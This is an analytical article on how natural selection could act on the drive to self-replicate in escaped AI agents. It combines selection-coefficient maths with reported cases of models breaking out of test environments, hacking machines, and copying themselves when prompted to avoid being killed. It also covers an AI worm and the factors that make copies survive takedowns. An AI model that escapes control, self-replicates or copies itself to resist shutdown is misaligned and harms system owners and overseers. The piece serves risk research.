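# What sets the sign and size of the selection coefficient for replication propensity in rogue AI agents

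## What a selection coefficient measures and what replication propensity is

In evolutionary biology, a selection coefficient, written s, measures how much faster one type of organism multiplies than another in the same population. The first type's share of the population grows if s is positive and shrinks if s is negative, and the change is faster when s is further from zero. The definition applies to anything that copies itself, with or without genes, as long as the copies resemble the original.

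Natural selection may come to act on AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a model, usually a language model, that takes actions on computers in pursuit of a goal. Most of its abilities are stored in the model's weights, a large file of numbers that training produces and that a computer can copy exactly. If agents escaped human control and copied themselves from machine to machine, some would probably try harder to copy than others. This stronger drive to replicate could have a positive or a negative s, because an attempt to copy can produce another agent, but it can also fail, use up computing power, or alert somebody who shuts the agent down.

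### Rogue agents, and what has happened so far

An agent is rogue when it does things that neither its developer nor its operator wanted or authorised. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes several types. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system. Breaking out is getting past the limits of the environment that was supposed to contain the agent. In a full escape, the agent keeps running on machines that its developer does not control. Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and infiltration by insiders are still hypothetical.

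The incidents of summer 2026 show why the types of activity need separating. In July, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the cases public by early August, only this one involved a breakout, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. In similar cases with Anthropic and OpenAI models, the models could break in without breaking out because they already had internet access, which an outside testing firm had given by mistake and the UK's AI Security Institute had given on purpose. Neither breaking out nor breaking in requires an agent to copy itself, and an agent can do both and still run only on its developer's machines, where the developer can switch it off.

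Separate evidence on copying comes from contained experiments. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents broke into target machines and started a working copy there, and a successful copy could repeat the process against a new target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6 to 19% of attempts and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, though these two were installing Qwen's weights rather than their own.

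*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), by Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, examines self-replication on cheap household devices. They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers in the weights) could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to string the steps together. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Critics object that the experiments do not show self-replication at all, because the controlling model ran elsewhere (Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). This is a serious objection, because a copy that depends on a model hosted elsewhere stops working when that host goes down. It does not apply to Palisade Research's result, in which the copy had its own model running on the machine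 that the agent had broken into.

Agents have copied themselves in contained tests, but by the end of October 2026 nobody had publicly reported an escaped population of agents that copies itself, let alone one that evolves. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), published on 31 October, still treats self-replicating AI as a future development. Nobody has therefore measured s for rogue agents in the wild, and any value is an inference from contained experiments, models and biology.

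### Growth rates and the coefficient

The growth rate r of a type of agent is the number of new working copies each existing copy produces per day, minus the number of copies lost per existing copy per day. A file of weights on a disk, with nothing running it, does not count as a working copy. If r stays constant, the number of copies after t days is the starting number times $e^{rt}$, and it doubles every $0.69/r$ days. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time "of days". If that meant two days, r would be about 0.35 per day.

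Comparing types takes some more vocabulary. The resident is the common type in the population. The variant is a type that differs from it in the trait under study, here the strength of the drive to replicate. A lineage is a group of agents linked by descent that share inherited weights, instructions or notes. The selection coefficient is then

$$s = r_{\text{variant}} - r_{\text{resident}}$$

and the ratio of variants to residents changes by a factor of $e^{st}$ over t days. Suppose that a variant makes up 1% of the population and has an s of 0.1 per day. The ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, a factor of 99, which takes about 46 days. With an s of 0.01 it takes about 460 days, by which time the defenders, the machines and the models may all have changed.

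Because s is a difference between growth rates, anything that changes both rates equally cancels out. Suppose a resident has r = 0.3 per day and a variant has r = 0.4, and defenders start removing both types at an extra rate of 0.5 per day. Both populations then shrink, at rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per day, but s is still 0.1, so the variant's share keeps rising while its numbers fall. A rise or fall in the number of rogue agents therefore doesn't show whether selection favors a stronger drive to replicate.

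### Per day or per generation

Biologists often state the selection coefficient s per generation. This causes little error for bacteria in one flask, since the competing strains usually divide at similar speeds. But it can give s the wrong sign for agents that differ in how hard they try to copy themselves, because trying harder is likely to change the length of a generation.

Suppose each resident agent turns into four copies every four days, and each variant agent turns into three copies every two days. Per generation, the variant grows less, by a factor of 3 against 4. Per day, the variant grows at $\ln 3 / 2 = 0.55$ and the resident at $\ln 4 / 4 = 0.35$, so s is +0.20 per day. After four days, one resident has become four agents and one variant has become nine. Someone who compared growth per generation would wrongly conclude that selection was removing the variant.

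Dividing a per-generation coefficient by the generation time gives the per-day figure only when both types have the same generation time. Otherwise, each type's growth rate needs its own conversion to days before the subtraction. Days are also the more practical unit because defenders find and remove agents in calendar time and cannot see when a generation ends.

### Propensity, skill and wanting copies

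Replication propensity, or the drive to replicate, is a heritable tendency to attempt copying. Its natural measure is the attempt rate a, the number of copying attempts per agent per day. Skill instead affects the success probability p, the chance that an attempt yields a working copy that can itself copy. An agent can be high in either a or p and low in the other, for example if it tries to copy itself every hour and always fails.

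Most experiments so far measure skill at replication. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test how well a model can obtain resources, get hold of model weights, install itself on new computers and stay there. The five models they tested passed many of these tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication at the time. Palisade Research's percentages are success rates per attempt, so they estimate p. Neither set of results measures a, the rate at which a model left to itself would attempt to replicate.

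The experiments that come closest to measuring replication propensity are by Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues tested 32 models, and 11 replicated when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". This result shows what models do under a particular instruction, which did not ask them to copy themselves. Copying was a means of survival and, in other experiments by Pan, a means of getting more computing resources.

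Propensity as defined here does not include motive. An agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown, one that does it to finish a task sooner, and one whose final goal is to have many copies may all have the same attempt rate on a given day, and selection that day acts on them in the same way. Their rates would probably diverge when conditions change. An agent that copies to survive may stop once it has a few safe backups, while one whose final goal is to have copies has no such stopping point. An attempt rate measured under threat may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate when there is no threat. The 11 models in Pan's study could have had attempt rates near zero without the prompt, in which case their propensity came mostly from the prompt rather than the weights.

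Realised copy number, the number of working copies an agent ends up leaving, depends on propensity and skill, but also on defenders, available machines and luck. Many loose arguments about AI evolution draw conclusions about propensity from copy number without justifying the step.

### Why "what copies more spreads" settles nothing

By definition, types that leave more copies become more common, so we cannot conclude from this that a stronger drive to replicate will spread.

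An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1972 makes the gap exact. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, rederives it as a starting point for a theory of AI lineages. Let f be fitness, the factor by which a type multiplies in one time step, and let z be any trait. Then the change in the average of z over one step is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, z)}{\bar f} + \text{average change in } z \text{ from parent to offspring}$$

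where the bar marks a population average, and the second average runs over parents in proportion to the offspring they leave. Now put fitness itself in the place of z, and suppose that offspring are identical to their parents. The second term vanishes, and the covariance of f with itself is a variance, which is never negative. Average fitness cannot fall. This is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, and it is the precise form of "what copies more spreads".

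If z is the attempt rate instead of fitness, selection is no longer guaranteed to raise its average, because the covariance between attempts and fitness can have either sign. Suppose that half of a population attempts one copy per day and the other half attempts three. Over one day, each low-attempt agent becomes 2 agents on average, while each high-attempt agent becomes only 1.5 because the extra attempts trigger takedowns. Average fitness rises from 1.75 to about 1.79, as Fisher's theorem requires, but the average attempt rate falls from 2 to about 1.86.

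### What has to be inherited

The second term of Price's equation accounts for inheritance. A parent's high attempt rate has a lasting effect on the population only if its copies tend to have a high attempt rate too.

If one model escapes and all its descendants run the same weights with the same instructions, selection has no variants to act on. The agents will still behave differently, because language models pick their words partly at random and every machine is different, and some will leave more copies than others. But copies don't inherit an advantage that came from chance or from the parent's machine. Lasting differences must come from different starting models, fine-tuning (further training that alters the weights), or changes in the prompts and notes that a parent passes on.

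The text route looks easiest because editing a prompt takes far less computing power than retraining a model. Palisade Research's agents already passed on their prompt and their harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes a test in which notes from earlier instances raised a small model's success rate from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Those notes passed on skill, but the test did not show whether a tendency to attempt copying passes down as reliably.

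Imperfect inheritance can cancel a variant's advantage. For example, a variant might have an s of 0.1 per day if its copies were always faithful, with each variant agent making 0.5 new copies per day. If one copy in five instead has the resident's attempt rate, because the parent rewrote the prompt or the copy ignored it, the variant loses 0.1 new members per agent per day, which reduces its advantage to zero.

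A copy's parentage can be unclear. When Opus 4.6 installs Qwen's weights on a new machine, the copy keeps the prompt and harness but runs on Qwen. Its skill is Qwen's, so Opus's 81% success rate does not carry over to the next generation.

Agents can also influence one another through text. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's agents left notes for one another during the Hugging Face attack. If a resident agent reads a note urging more copying and acts on it, the high-attempt type gains a member without any replication. Harris points out that a descendant lineage grows only when its members reproduce, but a group defined by a trait can also gain members from outside. A rising share of high-attempt agents therefore does not establish that s is positive, since persuasion could produce the same curve.

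### Fitness while humans allocate the compute

Harris's theory describes a situation in which AI systems design their successors and people decide which successors to run, which is different from an outbreak. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend on the program itself and that humans cannot set. Its fitness is the amount of computing resources that humans choose to give its descendants, perhaps based on measured performance at a task or on their own judgement after talking with the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, and it also refers to selection by the people who train, deploy and use them.

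When humans allocate computing power, a drive to replicate has little direct effect on fitness. A program that tries to copy itself a hundred times gets no more computing power unless somebody grants it. Traits that impress the allocator raise fitness, and Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, evolution selects for both deception and ability. As a remedy, he suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement.

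After a full escape, nobody controls the allocation, so the remedy is no longer available. Part of the mathematics still applies because, as Harris notes, the theory does not depend on how fitness arises. Fitness becomes the number of working copies a program starts and keeps running, and replication attempts directly contribute to both gains and losses in that number.

Two of Harris's simplifications matter much more in that setting. His programs reproduce in step, so his measure of long-run success, the lineage exponent, is a growth factor per generation. Escaped agents would copy at their own pace, so comparing their exponents would repeat the mistake in the example of the four-day resident and the two-day variant. He also gives each program a fixed fitness, but a type of agent would lose fitness during an outbreak as defenders learned to recognise it or machines ran short.

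Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever reproduces itself exactly, then average fitness converges on the highest value that any lineage can reach. Without locked copies, average fitness need not rise at all. This result does fit escaped agents rather well, because locked copies would be the normal case for agents that copy their weights and prompts unchanged. But the theorem concerns fitness, and it does not determine whether the fittest reachable agent attempts a copy every hour or once a month.

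Measuring s over a short window can mislead, because the lineage exponent depends on how all of a program's descendants fare over many generations. A program with high immediate fitness can have a low exponent. For example, an agent that spreads to a hundred machines in its first week would show a large positive s on day seven, even if that spread got its whole lineage noticed and removed in the second week.

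## Fitness as copying, survival and resource capture

Whether selection favors a stronger drive to replicate depends on survival as well as copying, so the calculation has to include both the copies gained from extra attempts and the copies lost because of them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from advanced AI, lists features that would let some copies outcompete others: evading detection, resisting interference and earning money efficiently. The first two help copies survive. The third is a form of resource capture, which means gaining and holding the machines, money or accounts that copies run on. The list doesn't include trying to copy more often, which is understandable because an extra attempt helps only if the copy it may produce outweighs the added risk and the compute used.

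### The accounting equation

In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) recommend assigning birth and death rates to organisms and deriving growth from them, instead of assigning a fitness value directly.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026) give the closest published accounting for AI agents in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They count active systems that can help add more, so a controller and its subagents count as one. In their simplest case, every agent makes one attempt to add agents per time interval. The average gain per agent is the success probability times the number of agents a success adds, and the population grows if this exceeds the fixed fraction of agents lost in each interval. Because all agents try at the same rate, the equation can combine losses caused by copying attempts with losses that occur over time. A selection coefficient for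 replication propensity has to separate the two.

The equation below makes it. It is this reference's own illustrative construction, and nobody has fitted it to data:

$$r = a\,p\,g - d_0 - a\,q\,K$$

The copying term, $apg$, is the product of the attempt rate $a$, the success probability $p$ and the compute support $g$. Compute support is the share of otherwise successful attempts for which the agent has enough computing resources, and it equals 1 when those resources are ample.

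The background removal rate $d_0$ is the number of copies lost per existing copy per day, regardless of copying behaviour. The last term, $aqK$, is the rate of losses caused by copying attempts. Exposure per attempt, $q$, is the chance that an attempt triggers a takedown, in which defenders remove running copies. Linked losses, $K$, are the number of copies of the same type that each triggered takedown removes. A type with $N$ agents triggers $aqN$ takedowns a day and loses $aqKN$ copies to them, or $aqK$ per agent.

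Resource capture affects two terms in the equation. An agent that holds many machines has a $g$ near 1, and an agent that keeps its accounts active has a low $d_0$, because a copy stops when its budget runs out or its credentials expire. Crawley and Tanaka give exhausted budgets and expired credentials as reasons for steady losses.

Now take a variant that differs from the resident only in its attempt rate, by an amount $\Delta a$. Subtracting one growth rate from the other removes $d_0$ and leaves

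$$s = \Delta a\,(p\,g - q\,K)$$

The bracket is the net return on one attempt, which is the expected number of copies gained minus the expected number of copies of the same type lost. If this return is positive, selection favours more frequent attempts.

### A running example

Suppose that the resident makes an attempt every two days (a = 0.5), succeeds in 40% of them (p = 0.4), has ample compute (g = 1) and loses 2% of its copies a day to background causes ($d_0$ = 0.02). Each attempt carries a 6% chance of a takedown (q = 0.06), which removes one copy (K = 1). Then

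$$r = 0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.02 - 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.15 \text{ per day}$$

and the population doubles about every 4.6 days. A variant with a = 0.6 grows at 0.184 per day, so s is +0.034 per day.

If each takedown now removes K = 10 copies of the same type, perhaps because defenders trace one account to all the machines it controls, the resident shrinks at 0.12 per day and the variant at 0.14, so s is −0.02. s changes sign when $qK = pg$, at a K of about 6.7.

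Exact totals of the resident's births and deaths are not enough to determine the sign of s, because it also depends on what caused the deaths. In the K = 10 case, the resident loses 0.32 copies per existing copy per day. If background causes accounted for all those losses, the same variant would have an s of +0.04, because its extra attempts would not add to its losses. If the resident's own attempts triggered all of them, s would be −0.024.

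The value p = 0.4 is an assumption, and contained experiments mostly suggest a lower value for models that copy themselves. When Palisade Research had copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attack one machine after another, the success rate was 19% on the first, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The table below varies only p and keeps the other values from the running example with K = 1.

| Success probability p | Where the value comes from | Resident's r | s of the variant |
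|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | assumed | +0.150 | +0.034 |
| 0.33 | Qwen3.6-27B, first machine | +0.115 | +0.027 |
| 0.19 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first machine | +0.045 | +0.013 |
| 0.09 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second machine | −0.005 | +0.003 |
| 0.06 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third machine | −0.020 | 0 |

Even these measured rates probably overstate the agents' ability to replicate. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and no defensive layers, the prompt named the target, and a run counted as a success once the new copy answered requests, whether or not it went on to copy itself.

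The percentages also exclude refusals, which were common. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B declined 77 of its 124 first-machine runs, so its 9 successes are 19% of the runs it attempted and 7% of all 124. In the equation, a refusal lowers the attempt rate a but does not change p.

### Growth by copying favours more copying

The running example had a negative s only when the population was shrinking. As long as p, g, q and K are constant, that is always so. Write m for the net return on an attempt, $pg - qK$. The growth rate is then $r = am - d_0$, which rearranges to

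$$a\,m = r + d_0$$

In a growing population r is positive, and $d_0$ cannot be negative, so m must be positive. A variant that differs only by a higher attempt rate then has a positive selection coefficient, $s = \Delta a\,m$, so selection favours more copying in any population that grows by copying.

Substituting for m also gives the size of the coefficient:

$$s = \frac{\Delta a}{a}\,(r + d_0)$$

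For the variant with 20% more attempts, that is 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034 per day, as before. Under these assumptions, one can calculate s from the growth rate, the background removal rate and the relative difference in eagerness, without measuring exposure or takedowns.

If $d_0$ is zero, r is $am$, and an agent with a higher attempt rate leaves the same number of copies over its life but leaves them sooner. That helps when each agent more than replaces itself and hurts when it doesn't. The same effect occurs in virus variants. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* compares SARS-CoV-2 variants that infect equally many people per case but take 15% more or less time to do it, and tracks how the selection coefficient changes with the level of transmission. The faster variant gains ground while cases rise and loses it while they fall.

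The converse of the corollary is false, because background removal can shrink a population even when replication attempts still increase fitness. In the running example, the resident population stops growing at K = 6, but s stays positive up to about K = 6.7. When K averages 6.4 over takedowns of different sizes, both types decline but selection still favours the more eager one.

A negative s in a growing population means that extra attempts either yield fewer copies than earlier ones did or carry a larger penalty. Suppose the variant with a = 0.6 has already used up the easy targets, and its success probability falls to 0.3. It then grows at 0.124 per day, against the resident's 0.15. Both types spread, but the resident, which attempts replication less often, spreads faster. How sharply returns fall and penalties rise also determines whether there is a best attempt rate.

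The proof covers only growth by copying. Crawley and Tanaka also count agents that a population recruits from AI systems already running elsewhere. If recruits joined both types at 0.15 per existing copy per day, the K = 10 population would grow at 0.03 per day even with an s of −0.02. People launching copies by hand would have the same effect. A rising number of agents is therefore evidence for a positive return on attempts only after these other sources are ruled out.

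### Private and shared costs

Linked losses count copies of the same type. A takedown may also remove copies of other types, and those losses affect selection quite differently.

Suppose that each triggered takedown still removes ten copies, but only one is the agent responsible and the other nine are picked at random from the whole population. While the variant is rare, the resident shrinks at 0.12 per day, as it did with K = 10. But the nine random losses fall on both types in proportion to their numbers, so each copy of either type faces the same extra risk of 0.27 per day. K is therefore only 1, and the variant shrinks at 0.086 per day. Its s is +0.034, the same as when each takedown removed one copy.

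In this example, each replication attempt adds 0.4 copies but leads to the loss of 0.6, so it shrinks the population. The type that makes the attempt loses only 0.06 copies, for a net gain of 0.34, because other types lose the rest. The types most prone to replicate therefore gain share throughout the decline, and their attempts speed it up. A defender who removes copies indiscriminately can wipe out such a population without ever selecting against the propensity to replicate.

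Anything that changes both growth rates equally cancels out of s, however large it is. Parsons, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Pathogen evolution in finite populations*, apply the same calculation to disease. A strain's growth rate is its transmission rate minus the rates at which hosts die of other causes, die because of the strain, and recover. When two strains compete, deaths from other causes and recovery are the same for both and cancel, leaving only the differences in transmission and in deaths caused by the strain.

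Research on ageing shows that the cancellation does not depend on the simple form of the accounting equation. Let $l_x$ be the chance of surviving to age x and $m_x$ the number of offspring at that age. The growth rate r of any such type solves the equation below, in which τ is an extra death rate that is the same at every age:

$$1 = \sum_x e^{-(r+\tau)x}\, l_x m_x$$

*Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* explains that raising τ lowers r by the same amount, because τ appears only in the sum r + τ. Two types therefore both have their r reduced by τ, even if their schedules of copying and loss are quite different, so s does not change. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age* uses this result to argue against the popular idea that a dangerous environment favours faster ageing merely because few animals live to be old.

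According to *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging*, the effect of outside causes of death on selection does not cancel if they strike some ages harder than others, or under certain kinds of crowding. Both exceptions could apply to agents. In the running example, about 18% of resident copies are less than a day old, compared with 21% of the variant's, because a type that copies more has a larger share of new copies. Defenders who mostly catch fresh installations would therefore catch a larger share of the variant's copies, even if they could not tell the types apart.

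Crowding affects selection less directly. According to *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, extra deaths leave the best-performing traits unchanged only when crowding lowers survival uniformly. If crowding lowers births instead, extra deaths change which traits do best. For agents, a sweep that clears machines may make room for new copies, and the type that tries to copy itself most often is well placed to fill it.

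Separating effects on one type from effects shared by all types also helps in tracking viruses. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* divides changes in an epidemic's average growth rate into a part due to selection among variants and a part due to the baseline. If each variant's growth rate is constant, the selection part equals the variance in growth rate among the variants. In the running example with equal numbers of both types, selection raises the average daily growth rate by about 0.0003 each day, or 0.002 over a week. A crackdown that removed an extra 10% of both types per day would lower that rate by about fifty times as much as a week of selection raises it.

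### A coefficient for a pair of variants in an environment

The formula for s contains $\Delta a$, so the size of s depends on how much the variant and the resident differ in a. Against the same resident, s is +0.034 per day for a variant with a = 0.6, +0.17 for one with a = 1 and −0.034 for one with a = 0.4. Changing the defenders or the machines changes the bracketed term, and so changes all of these values. A selection coefficient therefore describes one variant against one resident under stated conditions, not AI agents in general.

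*Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* reports a selection rate, calculated from laboratory experiments, for each pair of virus strains in each environment. The rate is per test period rather than per hour because the virus does not grow strictly exponentially, and an hourly rate would encourage people to extrapolate it.

Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, objects to reporting selection as a ratio of growth rates because the ratio does not determine how fast a variant's share changes. For agents, the ratio can also give the wrong direction of selection. With K = 10, the growth rates are −0.14 for the variant and −0.12 for its competitor, and their ratio of 1.17 would make the variant look 17% fitter although it is dying out faster. Six of the nine articles that Chevin reviewed published only ratios, so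 readers could not recover s from them. Experiments on agent replication would avoid this problem by publishing both growth rates.

How much a given s matters also depends on the resident's growth rate. At s = 0.034 per day, a variant that starts as 1% of the population needs about 135 days to reach half of it. In that time the resident would multiply more than half a billion-fold, so it would run out of machines long before then. The variant with twice the resident's attempt rate needs only 27 days, during which the resident multiplies about 58-fold. Under the linear equation, a slightly higher attempt rate therefore barely changes the population's makeup while growth lasts, but a variant with a much higher rate could take over during an outbreak of plausible size, provided that doubling the attempts doubled the yield.

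### What the equation leaves out

In the equation, new copies start copying at once, but real ones may first need time to find targets and gain access. Smith and colleagues show with a model of seeds and adult plants that births minus deaths gives the true growth rate only when new individuals mature instantly. The 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took in Palisade Research's tests would hardly matter at the running example's pace. But applying the plant model, which ignores deaths before maturity, to a delay averaging two days lowers the resident's growth rate from 0.15 to 0.113 per day and s from 0.034 to 0.020.

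This calculation also leaves out chance. With K = 1 the variant makes 0.24 copies and loses 0.056 per agent per day. If those events are independent, a lineage that starts from a single agent dies out with a probability of 0.056/0.24, or 23%, despite its advantage. Parsons and colleagues found that small numbers also affect which strain wins. A strain with high transmission and many deaths has a more variable growth rate than one with low transmission and few deaths, and when few hosts are infected the less variable strain can win even with lower average performance. The effect fades as the infected population grows, so it would matter most in the first days after an escape. Small numbers also limit K, because a variant with three copies cannot lose ten in one takedown. This protects a new type from large linked losses until it has spread.

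The equation also assumes constant conditions, but conditions change. Smith and colleagues give the example of a plant whose seeds can germinate or lie dormant. In steady conditions it is best for all the seeds to germinate, but in a variable climate the plant does better to hold some back, because a single drought year would otherwise wipe out its line. A sweep by defenders could similarly wipe out an agent type whose copies are all busy copying themselves at the time. The equation also omits crowding, which lowers the yield of attempts over time as suitable machines fill up.

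Finally, agents may help one another. Harris says his theory does not cover communication between AIs, but Crawley and Tanaka base their main result on it. When their agents share the work, the success probability rises with population size, so a population too small to grow can become large enough to grow without any change in any agent's skill. In their example, a population of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time. It needs a 20% success rate to break even, which it reaches at about 463 agents.

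The formula for s would still hold if the two types cooperated with each other in this way, because they would share one p. If each type helped only its own members, for instance because copies read only their own lineage's notes, a rare variant would start at a disadvantage. With those success probabilities, 20% for the common resident and 10% for a variant with 16 members, the resident in the running example grows at 0.05 per day and the more eager variant at 0.004, so s is −0.046 per day while the variant stays small.

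## How many more copies extra attempts yield

In the accounting equation, a variant that makes 20% more attempts gets 20% more copies. This holds only if the agent has time for the extra attempts and the extra copies work as well as the others.

### When drive limits copying

To copy itself, an agent finds a host (a machine that could run the copy), gains access to it, moves the weights there, starts inference, which means getting the model to run and answer requests, and passes on the task so that the new copy carries on. Call the total time for these stages T, and let w be the time the agent waits before it begins another attempt. If it makes one attempt at a time, its attempt rate is

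$$a = \frac{1}{w+T}$$

with both times in days. A stronger drive to replicate shortens w. It does not shorten T, which depends on the agent's skill, the hardware and the network.

The resident in the running example makes an attempt every 48 hours. The table shows s for a variant that waits half as long and for one that never waits, under three ways of splitting those 48 hours between waiting and copying. All values of s assume the running example's net return of 0.34 copies per attempt.

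| Time per attempt (T) | Resident's wait (w) | s with half the wait | s with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47 hours | +0.163 | +7.99 |
| 12 hours | 36 hours | +0.102 | +0.51 |
| 40 hours | 8 hours | +0.015 | +0.034 |

All three residents grow at the same rate, yet halving the wait gives about ten times the advantage when an attempt takes an hour as when it takes 40 hours. For small changes, cutting the wait by 1% raises the attempt rate by w/(w + T) percent, where w is the wait and T is the length of an attempt. An agent that spends 98% of its time waiting turns nearly all of its extra drive into extra attempts, while one that spends 17% of its time waiting turns about a sixth of it.

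Several stages could take that long. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, imagines an agent sending 100 GB through a company's network for every machine it hacks. He worries that defenders would notice, but each transfer would also take about 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or about 11 hours at 20 megabits per second.

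The agent's own reasoning can be slower still. In one experiment, Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. At that speed, an attempt that needed 56,000 tokens of reasoning and commands would take 40 hours (last row of the table).

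An agent could also run several attempts at once. This helps if the slow stage, such as a long download, happens on the other machine. It doesn't help if the attempts share one connection or one graphics processor (GPU, the chip that usually runs large models), because they then slow each other down.

### Copying in under an hour

If a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, as Palisade Research found, an agent's readiness to start another attempt would matter a great deal. Palisade built a public simulator that extrapolates from the success rates and times it measured. The technology blog Live in the Future reports that under the simulator's most favourable conditions, with no shortage of targets, Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That is a doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the 13,000 figure an upper bound, not a forecast.

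A simple calculation comes close to the same number. If every copy starts a new attempt every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round and reaches about 13,000 after 16 rounds, or twelve hours. If each copy instead waits 45 minutes after one attempt ends before starting the next, only eight rounds fit into twelve hours, and the population reaches about 115. When copying is fast and targets are unlimited, the number of copies depends almost entirely on drive.

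But Opus 4.6's copies ran on Qwen, so the 81% rate doesn't apply to the later rounds. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% rate and the same 45 minutes, 16 rounds would produce about 96 copies. At the 6% rate that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B achieved on its third machine, they would produce two or three.

Success rates have been rising quickly, though. Opus 4 had a success rate of around 5% in May 2025, according to The Decoder, so the best result rose about sixteenfold in roughly a year. Demystify, an anonymous blog, also describes a Qwen3.6-27B agent that went from a server in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy on each.

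Outside experts doubt that the rates would hold against real targets. O'Reilly compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also notes that the systems were deliberately vulnerable. The experts it consulted worry more about criminals using agents to automate known techniques.

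This objection is strong with respect to p. If only one machine in ten outside the laboratory has a weakness the agent can use, and the agent finds out only by trying, a success probability of 33% falls to 3.3%, even before any defender responds. An agent that can screen machines with little effort keeps its 33% per serious attempt but takes longer to find each host, which increases T instead of lowering p.

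### A worm on a small network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around a language model small enough to run on a single GPU. They ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, each time for seven days without human help. On average, it broke into 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven.

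If the 20.4 machines don't include the one where the worm started, the average run went from one copy to about 21 in a week, a growth rate of 0.44 per day and a doubling time of about 1.6 days. Growth was probably faster at first and slower once the easiest machines were infected. Reaching 21 copies in five generations takes about 1.5 new copies per copy, far below the explosive growth in the simulator.

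The worm is also the best source on where attempts fail. Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that it succeeded about 80% of the time at detecting a weakness, 53% at exploiting it and 88% at then copying itself, which it did with the help of ready-made tools. The product of these rates is about 37%. Exploitation was the weakest stage, so improving it would have raised p more than perfect copying would have.

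The worm had copied itself to 62% of the machines by the end of an average run, well above 37%. It probably got into some of them on a later try, which would make retrying the same target worthwhile. But the worm's designers decided how persistent it would be. Their software gave each phase of an attack a limited number of steps and then moved the worm on, often to a different target. The experiment had no variants with a weaker drive, so it can't show how much the persistence contributed.

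Guan and colleagues also included a shared bottleneck. Copies on machines without a GPU cannot run the model, so they send their reasoning to copies that have one. Suppose ten copies depend on a GPU that can support four attempts per day, and each copy would otherwise make 0.5 attempts per day. If all ten doubled their drive to replicate, they would still make only four attempts per day in total.

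One copy that is more eager than the rest could still gain at its neighbours' expense. If the GPU serves requests in proportion to how often each copy sends them, a copy that sends them twice as often as the other nine gets 0.73 attempts per day, while each of the others gets 0.36. With a net return of 0.34 copies per attempt, its s is +0.12 per day. If the GPU serves the copies in turn, each gets 0.4 attempts per day and s is zero. A shared bottleneck limits how fast the population grows, and the rule for sharing it determines whether selection favours more eager copies.

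Finding a host was easy in the test network because every target had at least one exploitable weakness and none had active defences. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* itself calls that density of weaknesses artificial, since a real network would mix weak machines with well-protected ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rates the study as stronger evidence of autonomous adaptation than of covert operation, which seems right. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public after its model's training had ended, so it can use new information, but the 37% still depends on there being a weakness to find.

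### Household devices and inherited notes

Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on cheap devices to have a doubling time of days, but they have not observed such growth. Their experiments tested whether models can complete the steps of replication. In the main experiment, GLM-5.2 had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across an isolated network of eight machines. It reached all eight machines in four of the five runs and seven in the other.

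That result does not mean p is close to 1. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the simplified tests left out some security steps, which made gaining access easier than in reality. GLM-5.2 was also installing a much smaller model than itself, and models of that size still struggled with the whole sequence, so most of the 39 installations might have been unable to produce another one.

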